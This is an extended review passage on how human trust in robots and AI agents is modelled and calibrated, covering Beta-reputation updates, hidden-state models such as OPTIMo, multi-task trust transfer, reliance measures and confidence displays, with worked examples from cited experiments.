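Guo and Yang use gains of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure as an illustration. With these gains, trust in an agent that is right 90% of the time settles near 18 / (18 + 5) = 0.78. At 70% it settles near 14 / (14 + 15) = 0.48, so a 20-percentage-point drop in reliability lowers trust by about 0.30.

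People's trust may take a long time to reach its limit. For the average values of Chung and Yang's Bayesian group, α₀ + β₀ is 360, while 100 trials with a detector that is right 66% of the time add only about 210. Trust would rise from 0.64 to 0.66 during the experiment, still short of its limit of about 0.70. Half an hour with a machine may therefore reveal more about a person's initial expectations than about her eventual level of trust.

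The formula describes how much people trust, not how much they should. A Beta distribution can also be used to estimate how much trust is warranted. In *Trust beyond reputation* (2011), a software agent uses one to estimate the probability that a partner will act as expected in a transaction. It starts with α = β = 1 and adds 1 to α for each success and 1 to β for each failure. After 9 successes in 10 transactions, the estimate is 10/12, or 0.83, and with more data it approaches the partner's true success rate. Guo and Yang's gains, by contrast, come from the ratings people gave, whether or not that trust was warranted.

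An owner whose trust settles at 0.78 therefore does not necessarily undertrust a robot that succeeds 90% of the time. Her rating is a point on a scale of trust, and she may not have meant it as a probability. If her cups are heirlooms, she may also have good reason to let one failure outweigh two successes. The model does not contain a standard for judging whether her trust is calibrated.

### Finer steps and word of mouth

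The original model updates trust only when a task ends, but a person watching a robot arm swing towards an obstacle may lose trust well before that. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) updates α or β at each of 20 steps within a task. The robot arm in the study carried a tile past an obstacle. A person first demonstrated the task by moving the arm by hand. The researchers used the demonstrations to train the robot's policy by imitation and to learn a reward function that scores every step between −1 and 1.

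A step with a reward above a threshold adds ws × reward to α. Any other step adds wf × e^|reward| to β, and older experience counts for less. The fitted gains were 3.79 for good steps (ws) and 4.54 for bad ones (wf). Dagdanov and colleagues present this as agreeing with the finding that failures matter more than successes. But part of the asymmetry comes from the formula itself. The exponential is never less than 1 and the reward is never more than 1, so with these gains even the mildest bad step adds more to β than the best good step adds to α.

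One participant, who had technical experience with robots, tested the model. On the two successful runs, the version that updates only at the end of a task came closer to his rating, with errors of 5.6 and 0.1 percentage points against 9.3 and 0.9 for the fine-grained version. On the next three runs, the fine-grained version was much closer, with errors of 8.9, 3.5 and 0.2 points against 18 to 19. In the first run, it estimated that trust dropped below 10% halfway through and recovered to 21%. The participant gave ratings only at the end of each run, so this estimated drop and recovery could not be checked.

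Tallying successes and failures looks convenient for reinforcement learning agents because they already have a reward for each step, but that reward may not match what the user values.

Trust can also change without any contact with the machine, because people talk to each other. *Enabling Team of Teams* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) extends trust modelling to teams with several people and several robots. It distinguishes direct experience of working with a robot from indirect experience through a teammate. A tally can include both. A person can add something to α if a colleague trusts a drone more than she does, and to β if the colleague trusts it less. It makes sense for the addition to be larger when she trusts the colleague's judgement. In an experiment with 15 pairs of people, each searching for targets with two drones, the extended model predicted trust significantly better than a baseline.

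### What counts as a success

All these tallies depend on sorting experience into successes and failures, but people do not weigh all failures, or all successes, equally. In the memory experiment, trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led someone to abandon a correct answer, but by only 3.7 when the person ignored the advice and stayed right. Trust rose by 1.9 points when correct advice fixed someone's mistake and by 1.2 when it confirmed an answer the person had already chosen. The aid's performance was the same within each pair of cases, and only the person's answers differed.

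The effect of a failure on trust also depends on the difficulty of the task and the cause of the failure. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite evidence that people judge automation more harshly when it fails at something easy. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) describes a study of autonomous vehicles in which problems inside the system, such as a failed sensor, affected trust more than outside causes such as roadworks. A modeller can use different gains for different tasks, as *ToP-ToM* (2023) does for the simulated person its robot interacts with. However, each distinction adds parameters that must be estimated from the few ratings a new user provides.

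The person also has to notice the outcome. Guo and Yang assume that she learns it immediately after each task, and in Chung and Yang's experiment the screen showed whether the detector had been right before participants rated it. Outside a laboratory, people can mistake a wrong answer for a right one. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time and its user misses half of its mistakes. The adviser then appears to her to be right 85% of the time, and with gains of 20 and 50 her trust settles near 0.69 instead of 0.48. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* addresses a related problem, that supervisors receive information from a machine only intermittently. Its model, fitted to data from 51 people, takes in information only when certain events occur and switches between linear rules, so that good and bad performance can have unequal effects on trust.

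A robot's messages can also outweigh its performance, at least briefly. Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, ran an online search game in which players decided each round whether to accept a robot's findings before seeing its score. When a robot that had always scored well warned that it would not identify targets accurately, the number of players who trusted it fell from 23 to 13. When a robot that had always scored badly apologised and promised to do better, the number rose from 10 to 18. Players began to ignore the messages after two rounds. A tally of successes and failures would have predicted the opposite change in both cases, though the results are preliminary and the groups were small.

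The assumption of constant reliability is the hardest to keep for a learned policy. Since the Beta model only adds to α and β, it ignores the order of events. With the cup robot owner's starting values, trust ends at exactly 0.5 whether ten safe trips come before five broken cups or after them, though few owners would feel the same about those two robots. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024), the order of an agent's good and bad performances affected trust, possibly because people gave more weight to recent events. Guo and Yang call for tests with a robot that learns and improves. In their model, that robot's early failures would stay in β at full weight long after it had stopped making them.

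## Trust modelled as a hidden state of the user

A person's decision to take over from a robot or leave it alone gives some indication of what she thinks of it. Hidden-state models estimate trust from these decisions as well as the robot's record, whereas a tally uses only the record. Hidden-state models can therefore update their estimate after every decision without stopping to ask for a rating, provided that people's decisions reflect their trust.

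### How an action becomes evidence

Nobody can observe trust directly. A hidden-state model assumes that trust rises and falls with the robot's performance, and that people with less trust are more likely to intervene. If both assumptions hold, an intervention is evidence of low trust, and Bayes' rule determines how strong that evidence is.

Suppose a hospital worker can either let a robot deliver medicine on its own or steer it by remote control, and her trust in the robot is either high or low. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, estimated that people with high trust steer in 9% of complex deliveries, and people with low trust in 54%. Before the next complex delivery, the model gives a 60% chance that her trust is high, and she then decides to steer.

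high trust, and she steers: 0.60 × 0.09 = 0.054

low trust, and she steers: 0.40 × 0.54 = 0.216

chance of high trust, given that she steered: 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.216) = 0.20

One intervention has cut the chance of high trust from 60% to 20%. Sending the robot would have raised it only to 75%. Steering is stronger evidence because low-trust people steer six times as often as high-trust people, while high-trust people send the robot only twice as often as low-trust people.

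The model then carries the estimate forward to the next delivery. In the fitted model, a success never lowers high trust and turns low trust into high trust 21% of the time. If she sent the robot and it succeeded, the estimate therefore rises from 75% to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.21, or about 80%. The two steps repeat for each delivery: the model uses her action to revise its estimate of her current trust, then uses the outcome to predict her trust at the next delivery.

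This is an input-output hidden Markov model. The inputs are events that can change trust, such as a failed delivery, and the output is the person's action. A robot that also used the trust estimate to choose its own actions would need a POMDP, like the one in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*.

The inferred trust level depends on the estimated chance of each choice at each level. For simple deliveries, the estimated chance that a user with high trust would steer was zero. Under the model, a single decision to steer would therefore mean that her trust was low, even if she had sent the robot on the previous fifty deliveries.

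### OPTIMo

OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model that Xu and Dudek introduced in 2015, works on the same principle with a finer scale. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, sets it out in detail. Trust can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the model keeps a probability for each of 300 narrow bands in that range. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, meaning a diagram of which quantities influence which, repeated at every time step. A step usually lasts three seconds, and the model has five inputs:

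- the robot's performance, judged by how often its software fails to produce a steering command
- whether the person intervened
- whether there was an outside reason to intervene, such as a change of target
- button presses with which the person reports that trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same
- occasional ratings of trust on a continuous scale

The robot's performance shifts the estimate, and the person's responses then correct it. The expected shift is linear:

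expected trust = previous trust + a + b × performance + c × change in performance

For one participant, the fitted weights were a = −0.0089, b = 0.0153 and c = 0.0029. Performance was scored 1 when good and 0 during a failure. Three seconds of good work therefore raised expected trust by 0.0064. The first three seconds of a failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further three seconds lowered it by 0.0089.

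A second equation gives the chance of an intervention:

P(intervention) = S(w₀ + w₁ × trust + w₂ × change in trust + w₃ × outside reason)

The function S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The weight w₀ represents the person's general readiness to step in, which Xu calls a predisposition to micromanage. For the same participant, w₀ was 131.2 and w₁ was −157.1. At a steady trust of 0.8 with no outside reason to intervene, the sum is 5.5 and the chance of an intervention is 99.6%. At 0.9, the sum is −10.2 and the chance is almost zero. The participant in effect switched between intervening and not intervening at a trust of about 0.84. The weight on changes in trust was so large (−9,887) that a fall of 0.004 within three seconds would also trigger an intervention, even from full trust. An intervention could therefore mean that trust was fairly low, or that it was high but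 had just fallen slightly.

Xu tested the model on 21 robotics researchers, most of them graduate students. They supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and forest paths, and they took over the steering when they saw fit. The drone's software adapted to their corrections, though not by reinforcement learning. Xu fitted a separate model to each person's first five sessions and used it to predict the trust ratings they gave after the last five.

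OPTIMo's typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 when it ran in three-second steps and 0.12 with one step per session. A version of Lee and Moray's time-series model fitted to each participant separately, which used only the robot's failures as input, had an error of 0.32. But a version fitted to all participants together, with an extra measure of performance, had an error of 0.14. OPTIMo's advantage therefore depends a good deal on which model it is compared with.

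OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with reported trust for only a third of the participants, each of whom gave just five ratings in the test. A simple running total of the "gained" and "lost" button presses did so for 38%. OPTIMo also used those presses, so the test does not show how well interventions alone would reveal trust. Interventions do seem to carry some information, since in Xu's data their frequency had a much stronger link to a person's trust ratings than the frequency of the robot's failures did.

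### Explanations, apologies and denials

In their hospital study, Mangalindan and colleagues used a hidden-state model to compare ways of repairing trust after a failure. They recruited 19 people online and analysed 16, leaving out three who did not seem to take the task seriously. Each participant handled 60 deliveries while counting coloured shapes, which stood in for sorting medicine. The simulated robot did not learn, and it succeeded 75% of the time on both simple and complex deliveries.

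After every failure, the screen showed one of four kinds of message from the robot. A short explanation named the fault, such as mixed-up room numbers. A long one also described the remedy, for example that staff had cleaned a smudged camera. The other two were an apology with a promise, and a denial that blamed someone else. The researchers pooled everyone's choices and estimated how often trust would change between its two states:

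| What happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| The person steered | 14% | 0% |

Denial worked best for keeping trust high but did not help restore it. By these figures, a long explanation is more likely than a denial to result in high trust whenever the estimated chance of high trust before the message is below about 42%. Most participants would have started in that range, since the model put the initial chance of low trust at 94%. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials when the robot is to blame.

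I would be wrong to rank the messages firmly on this evidence.

The study had no condition in which the robot failed and stayed silent, so it cannot show that any message was better than none. The counts were also small. Even if all 16 participants had sent the robot every time, there would have been about 240 failures, or 60 for each message. Each trial also used a robot with a new name, so the promise that came with an apology was from a robot the participant would not meet again.

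Remedies matter to people whose trust is low, and this is the only result with some outside support. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, pessimistic participants cared more about seeing a robot correct its error than about its social expressions. Optimistic participants forgave single errors and were largely indifferent to apologies.

Participants in the hospital study also rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. The researchers had fitted the model to people's choices, not to these ratings, so the ratings were a fair check on whether the hidden state represented trust. They averaged the ratings and the model's estimates over groups of three trials, then fitted a curve to the median estimate at each rating. On this curve, the estimated chance of high trust rises from about 16% at a rating of 3 to 82% at a rating of 7. But medians don't show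 how often the estimate is wrong for an individual, and the check used the same people whose choices the model was fitted to.

### Expectations about the robot

A hidden state with one dimension can show that trust has fallen, but not what the person now believes about the robot. In *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, Zahedi and colleagues begin with those beliefs. A person has an idea of how the task should go and derives a standard from it, which they call a contract. She is also unsure what kind of robot she is dealing with, so she has several possible mental models of it, each with a probability. Her trust increases with her overall belief that the robot will meet the standard:

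P(standard met) = Σ P(standard met | mental model) × P(mental model)

Suppose the owner of the cup robot thinks there is a 70% chance that its gripper is suitable for glass. If it is, the robot will deliver a wine glass safely 95% of the time, and if not, 20% of the time. Her belief in success is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.73. If the robot drops a glass, the chance of a suitable gripper falls to 13% by Bayes' rule, and her belief in success falls to 0.30. An owner who was already certain that the gripper was suitable would blame bad luck, and her belief would stay at 0.95. Explanations are also easy to model, because telling the first owner which gripper the robot has would change her trust before the robot had carried anything.

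The theory also covers Lee and See's three types of information. Performance corresponds to what the person thinks the robot can do, purpose to the goal she thinks it has, and process to how closely its plan matches the one she would choose. Reliance is a separate calculation, in which she accepts the robot's decision if

P × gain from success − (1 − P) × loss from failure > −cost of refusing

where P is her belief that it will meet the standard.

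To test the theory, Zahedi and colleagues showed each of 123 people a description of a robot and then one of six videos of it at work. Each person answered 15 questions about trust before and after the video. The videos were staged to show the robot lifting a heavy block or failing to, taking the easy block or needlessly unstacking others first, and helping the participant's friend or the friend's rival in a stacking contest.

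All three favourable videos raised trust. Of the unfavourable ones, only the failed lift lowered it significantly. Trust fell slightly when the robot helped the rival, and it rose when the robot unstacked blocks needlessly, although participants had read that the robot should always take the easiest way. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the robot's success outweighed its odd method. If so, people may readily forgive a learned policy's odd behaviour as long as it completes the task.

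The questionnaire may partly explain the weak result for the rival. Its items are designed to measure people's faith that the robot will complete the task, not whose side they think it is on. Someone who watched the robot efficiently help the wrong person could reasonably give it high scores.

### Trust in one task and in another

People can also trust the same robot with one job and not with another. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) studied how trust carries over from one task to another. The 32 participants took part in two experiments, one with a real robot that fetched objects and moved around a flat, and one with a simulated self-driving car. In each experiment, they saw two similar tasks with preprogrammed successes or failures, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 for three tasks they had not seen.

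In the household tasks, trust in an unseen task differed from trust in the task just seen by an average of 0.28 points when the two were of the same kind and 1.78 points when they were of different kinds. After a success in the driving simulator, the gap was 1.25 points when the unseen task was easier and 2.43 when it was harder, so people's trust in the car carried over more from difficult tasks to easy ones than from easy tasks to difficult ones. General trust, measured with Muir's questionnaire, correlated at over 0.9 with trust in closely similar tasks, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of a different kind.

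Soh and colleagues therefore replace the single number with a function that gives a trust level for every task. One version uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a whole function from a few observations. Each task is a point in a space, which the model learns from the words in the task's description, and the similarity of two tasks depends on the distance between them:

similarity = exp(−distance²)

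At a distance of 0.5 the similarity is 0.78, and at a distance of 2 it is 0.02. Watching the robot pick up a can would therefore raise trust in its handling of a bottle a lot, but hardly raise trust in its navigation. The most accurate version adds a neural network that corrects the Bayesian update, which suggests that people do not revise their trust strictly by Bayes' rule.

On tasks left out of the fitting, this version had an average error of 0.156 for household tasks and 0.163 for driving, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.195 and 0.222 for a model with a single trust number. Much of the gain seems to come from modelling what people expected before they saw anything. In tests on new people, a Gaussian process without those expectations was only slightly better than the single-number model for household tasks (0.175 against 0.182) and no better for driving.

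Descriptions in words are also an unreliable guide to what a robot can do. After a simulated history in which the robot avoided obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model predicted sensible trust values of 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.61 for "Pick up a banana", but it also predicted 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon".

### Ability and aims

Soh and colleagues modelled only trust in what a robot can do. A passenger might be sure that a self-driving car can handle a busy junction and still worry that it will take risks to save time. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* examined both kinds of belief with 400 online participants, who decided whether to let a drone choose where to search for targets or give up three points to steer it themselves. The experimenters told half of them that the drone was a robot and the other half that another person was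 controlling it. In both cases, a program with fixed rules controlled the drone. The program varied in how well it coped with bad weather and how much risk it took for a larger reward.

Among people who thought they had a robot, overall trust was more closely related to ratings of the robot's ability (coefficient 0.42) than to ratings of its appetite for risk (0.18). In their decisions, however, people who preferred the riskier option delegated more to a drone they saw as a risk-taker, while those who preferred the safer option delegated less to it.

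The researchers compared models of these decisions using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better). A model with overall trust alone scored 82 points worse than the full model. Leaving out intention worsened the full model's score by 84 points, and leaving out ability worsened it by 39. A trust rating may mostly reflect how competent a robot seems, while the decision to delegate depends heavily on whether the robot's goals match the person's. If so, modelling users' beliefs about a reinforcement learning agent's reward would be at least as important as modelling their beliefs about its success rate. However, "intention" here meant little more than a taste for risk, and the pattern might differ for a drone that worked against its user.

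### Other reasons for taking over

All the models that infer trust from behaviour depend on the premise that interventions reflect trust. The hospital study shows how easily high stakes can lead people to intervene for other reasons. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering always earned 30. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot was worth 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average. Sending it was the better choice only for someone who believed that it would succeed more than 87% of the time. A participant who knew the true success rate and cared only about points would have steered in every trial, and the model would have rated her trust as low.

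*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) discusses how people with a high internal locus of control, who see events as depending on their own actions, may struggle to hand control to a robot. They may then never see enough of its behaviour to come to trust it. But all the participants had an average or high internal locus of control, so the study could not compare them with people who had a low one.

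Someone who is bored with counting shapes might steer the robot for a change, which would leave the same record as distrust. A heavy workload could instead make people look more trusting. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), people behaved more trustingly towards a robot, as measured by an economic game, in highly demanding tasks than in undemanding ones. People may also step in to teach an agent that learns from corrections, like Xu's drone.

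Three studies give direct evidence that trust and behaviour can change separately. Xu's participants went through the same scenarios twice and intervened about as often the second time, but their trust ratings had changed significantly. In the drone delegation study, people who thought their partner was a person reported more trust than those who thought it was a robot, but they did not delegate significantly more. *Why not both?* (2023), a study of AI advice, found that in trials where people switched to the model's answer, their trust was 5.5% higher and their reliance 33% higher.

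One response is to give the other causes hidden states of their own. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, modelled trust, perceived risk and mental workload separately for 16 people in a driving simulator. The model fitted several of them well, and depending on the person, their reliance was driven mainly by trust, perceived risk or both. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) models lane changes between a human driver and an autonomous car. It separates the driver's slowly changing belief about the car from their short-term strategy. The belief affects the driver's actions only through the strategy, so each action is weaker evidence of the belief.

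More hidden states also mean more ways to explain the same actions. A driver who keeps taking the wheel might have low trust and a normal sense of risk, or normal trust and a strong sense of risk. Jeevanandam and Jain could tell these apart partly because they also asked drivers to report their states during the drive. An experiment can go further by changing one possible cause at a time:

| Reason for taking over | What to change or ask | Sign of this reason |
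|---|---|---|
| Doubts about ability | Ask beforehand whether the robot will succeed | People take over when they expect failure |
| Different aims | Ask what they would do and what they expect the robot to do | People take over when the two answers differ |
| High stakes | Vary the points at random, with the same robot | Takeovers change but predictions of success do not |
| Boredom or workload | Vary the side task at random | Takeovers change with the side task |
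| Wish for control | Charge for taking over from a robot they expect to do well | People still pay to take over |

In the hospital study, for example, cutting the reward for steering from 30 points to 0 would lower the belief needed to send the robot from 87% to 67%. Someone who put the robot's chances at 75% would switch to sending it, but someone who put them at 40% would keep steering.

The drone delegation study already had several of these features. Before each decision, participants said where they would send the drone, where they expected it to go and whether they expected it to succeed there, and they lost points if they took over. Someone who expected the drone to go where she wanted and succeed there, but still gave up points to steer it, must have had a reason other than doubts about its ability or aims. The questions might make people think harder about the decision, though. Outside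 a laboratory, researchers can't randomly vary the stakes of a medicine delivery, but a robot could occasionally ask the person who takes over whether she expected it to fail.

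## Calibrated trust

To tell whether someone trusts an agent too much, researchers need to estimate both how much she trusts it and how much trust it deserves. In most experiments, they set the machine's reliability themselves. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust. They could identify the system as using machine learning in only five studies, partly because many researchers called their systems "automated" without giving further detail. All 96 studies took place in a laboratory or online.

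### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well a person's trust matches an agent's capabilities. The terms are easiest to illustrate if we treat trust as the success rate the person expects, although a trust rating from a questionnaire is not a probability.

Calibration is the overall match between trust and trustworthiness. If the cup robot delivers 90% of cups safely and its owner expects 99%, she overtrusts it by 9 percentage points.

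Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a user tries three robots that succeed 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, but expects them to succeed 68%, 70% and 72% of the time. Her average expectation equals their average success rate, but her trust varies by only 4 points across robots whose capability varies by 40.

Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time with cups and 50% of the time with doors. An owner with high functional specificity expects about 90% and 50%, while one with low functional specificity might expect 70% for both. Temporal specificity concerns changes over time. If poor light cuts the robot's success with cups to 60% every evening, an owner with high temporal specificity lowers her expectations each evening and raises them again in the morning. An owner who always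 expects 80% may be right on average but expects too much in the evening.

Common measures of calibration can miss these differences. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, researchers most often compare people's trust in a reliable system with their trust in an unreliable one, and treat trust as calibrated if the reliable system gets more. The owner of the three robots would pass this test, although she overtrusts the worst robot by 18 points. Other researchers correlate trust with capability, and her correlation would be 1. A third group compares people's behaviour with an ideal. In one image-checking task, for example, handing 18 images to an automated aid counted as overtrust and handing over 10 as undertrust. But people may hand over more images just to save work.

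Testing functional specificity requires several tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses three and fixes the AI's accuracy on each. It also cites earlier research which found that people's beliefs about an AI often lag behind its true performance.

### Appropriate reliance

Trust can be right on average while the person relies on the agent at the wrong times. Suppose an agent gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. The user expects it to be right 80% of the time and follows its advice in 80 cases:

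| | User relies | User does not rely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 60 (appropriate reliance) | 20 (underreliance) |
| Agent wrong | 20 (overreliance) | 0 (appropriate refusal) |

Her trust and her rate of reliance both match the agent's reliability, but she relied on the agent every time it was wrong. If she gets three quarters of the other 20 cases right by herself, she scores 60 + 15 = 75, which is less than the 80 she would have scored by following all the advice. Someone with the same average trust who refused only the 20 wrong answers, and got three quarters of those cases right alone, would score 80 + 15 = 95.

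Users can't work out which recommendations to reject from an agent's overall success rate. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) point out in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* that a test accuracy of 99% does not show whether the current case is the one in a hundred that the agent gets wrong. They therefore define trust calibration as a decision about each recommendation, a narrower definition than Lee and See's.

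The table classifies reliance in hindsight, but sending the cup robot may be a good decision even on a trip when it breaks a cup. Whether to rely on an agent also depends on how well the user would do without it. An agent that is right 60% of the time is still useful to someone who would be right only 50% of the time.

Better-calibrated beliefs about a system do not always change how much people rely on it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

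Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, measure miscalibration by the reward it costs:

calibration distance = reward from the best possible decisions − reward actually obtained

With one point per correct answer, the user in the table has a distance of 100 − 75 = 25. The user who refused only wrong answers has a distance of 5. In those five cases, neither she nor the agent had the right answer, so choosing the other's answer would not have helped. The measure can therefore count a lack of ability as misplaced trust.

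Henrique and Santos also trained a contextual bandit to indicate whose opinion to trust. A contextual bandit is a simple reinforcement learner whose choices earn rewards but do not affect the next situation. On data from three earlier studies, following its indications would have earned 10% to 38% more reward. They have not yet tested how people respond to the indicator.

### Warranted trust

Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time, and two owners both expect that rate. One has watched it make fifty trips, while the other likes its friendly voice. Both are calibrated, but the second is right only by coincidence, because they would have expected 90% from any robot that sounded like that.

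In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call trust warranted when the agent's actual trustworthiness causes it. By this definition, only the first owner's trust is warranted. If worn wheels cut the robot's success rate to 60%, she would lower her expectations as cups broke, while the second owner might go on trusting the robot because of its voice.

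Jacovi and colleagues also argue that people always trust an agent to do something specific, which they call a contract, and that researchers should make the contract explicit. They give the example of a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance. If it does better on some kinds of case than on others, and the user can recognise those kinds, she can reasonably trust it on them.

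Wischnewski and colleagues list a system's reputation and human-like appearance as sources of unwarranted trust, because neither makes the system more reliable. This seems too strict for reputation. If a robot's good reputation comes from people who have used it, its performance still indirectly causes a new owner's trust. Explanations can also lead to unwarranted trust. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, warn that explanations generated by a language model can be convincing even when they are wrong or do not reflect the robot's internal reasoning.

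### Choosing a yardstick

Different measures of a reinforcement learning agent's trustworthiness can give different results. The cup robot slips on one in ten trips on average. Suppose it slips on 25% of trips on the one day in four when someone has mopped the floor, and on 5% of trips on other days. A second robot always takes the long, dry route.

| Yardstick | Short-route robot | Long-route robot |
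|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 5.1 | 4 |
| Success rate after mopping | 75% | 100% |
| Worst case | −21 | 4 |
| Average reward if a broken cup costs 60 points | 1.1 | 4 |

The short-route robot does better on the designers' reward, but the long-route robot does better on the other three measures, including the last, which uses the penalty that an owner with heirloom cups might choose. An owner who preferred the long-route robot would be undertrusting the short-route robot by the first measure and judging it correctly by the last. Average reward is also hard to compare with trust ratings, because a score of 5.1 does not correspond to any particular rating from 1 to 7.

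Lee and See define trust in terms of help with the person's own goals, which supports the last measure. That measure is also the hardest to apply, since few owners could say how many points a cup is worth. For a single decision, such as whether to send the robot across a freshly mopped floor, the owner needs to know its chance of success in that situation and have a sense of how bad failure would be for her. The worst case deserves more weight when the loss is irreversible, but using it alone would rule out almost any agent that can fail badly.

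To compute the calibration distance, someone still has to decide whose rewards to count. An experimenter who reports overtrust should therefore say whose rewards they counted, just as Jacovi and colleagues ask for an explicit contract.

### Showing the agent's confidence

Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, use the term "algorithmic assurances" for features that designers add to an agent to calibrate its user's trust. One example is a display of the agent's confidence. A learned value does not provide this directly. The figure 5.1 combines the chance of a broken cup with its cost and the length of the route. An agent with a model of its task could assess its own competence in four steps:

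1. Start from the current situation, such as a freshly mopped floor.
2. Simulate many trips under its policy.
3. Count the share of trips that meet the user's standard, such as an unbroken cup.
4. Show the user that share, which would be about 75% here if the model were accurate.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model. A robot whose training included no rugs might report 95% confidence and then trip on one. Cancro and colleagues describe another kind of display that shows how closely the current case resembles the training data. When the resemblance is poor, users should give little weight to high confidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that agents' own confidence statements are often poorly calibrated and may mislead users. It proposes testing whether estimates based on an agent's measured consistency and predictability work better.

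People can learn to correct for misleading confidence figures with enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust: How Humans Mentally Recalibrate AI Confidence Signals*, showed 200 people a simulated AI's answers about which colour of dot was most numerous, along with its confidence in each answer. Participants judged whether each answer was right and immediately learned whether they were correct. The colours were equally numerous, so only the AI's confidence could help them judge. The AI was right half the time in every group, but an ideal observer could have used its confidence to judge 97% of its answers correctly.

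| AI's confidence | Best rule for judging it right | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers model this learning with an equation that converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into the chance v that the person thinks it is right:

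log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the AI's confidence. After each answer, with g = 1 if the AI was right and g = 0 if it was wrong, both change in proportion to the person's error:

new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w can differ between right and wrong answers. On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so when an AI claimed 90% confidence, they estimated an 89% chance that it was right. If the AI was then wrong and both learning rates were 0.1, their estimate for the next 90% claim would fall to 83%.

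In the reversed condition, learners ended with a clearly negative w, meaning they treated high confidence as a bad sign. But 44% of participants in that condition did not get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Those people had mostly stopped using the confidence figure instead of learning to reverse it. The relationship between confidence and accuracy stayed fixed in all four groups, but an update to a learned policy could change that relationship and force users to learn it again.

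### Cues when someone relies too much

A constant display is easy to ignore. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested cues that appear only when someone seems to be relying on an agent too much. They infer trust from a person's choice, assuming that someone who relies on the agent expects it to do better than she would. Relying on the agent when it is less likely to succeed than she is counts as overtrust, and doing the task herself when the agent would do better counts as undertrust.

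Strictly speaking, the rule detects inappropriate reliance rather than miscalibrated trust. Suppose someone expects a 70% success rate from an agent that achieves 60%, and she would achieve 75% herself. She overtrusts the agent, but the rule would not detect this because she would rightly do the task herself.

Participants in the experiment flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints. At each one, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or check a photograph themselves. The drone was scripted to be right 90% of the time for the first six checkpoints, after which a thunderstorm cut its reliability to 50%. An indicator on the screen showed this drop to everyone.

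During the storm, a cue appeared when a participant chose automatic inspection and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. One group never saw a cue. The analysis includes the 116 of 194 participants who inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time. The storm figures cover checkpoints 10 to 15.

| Cue | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
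|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a cue, people did not significantly change their behaviour, even though the indicator showed that the drone had become unreliable. All four groups with cues switched to manual inspection significantly more often. The written warning, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect.

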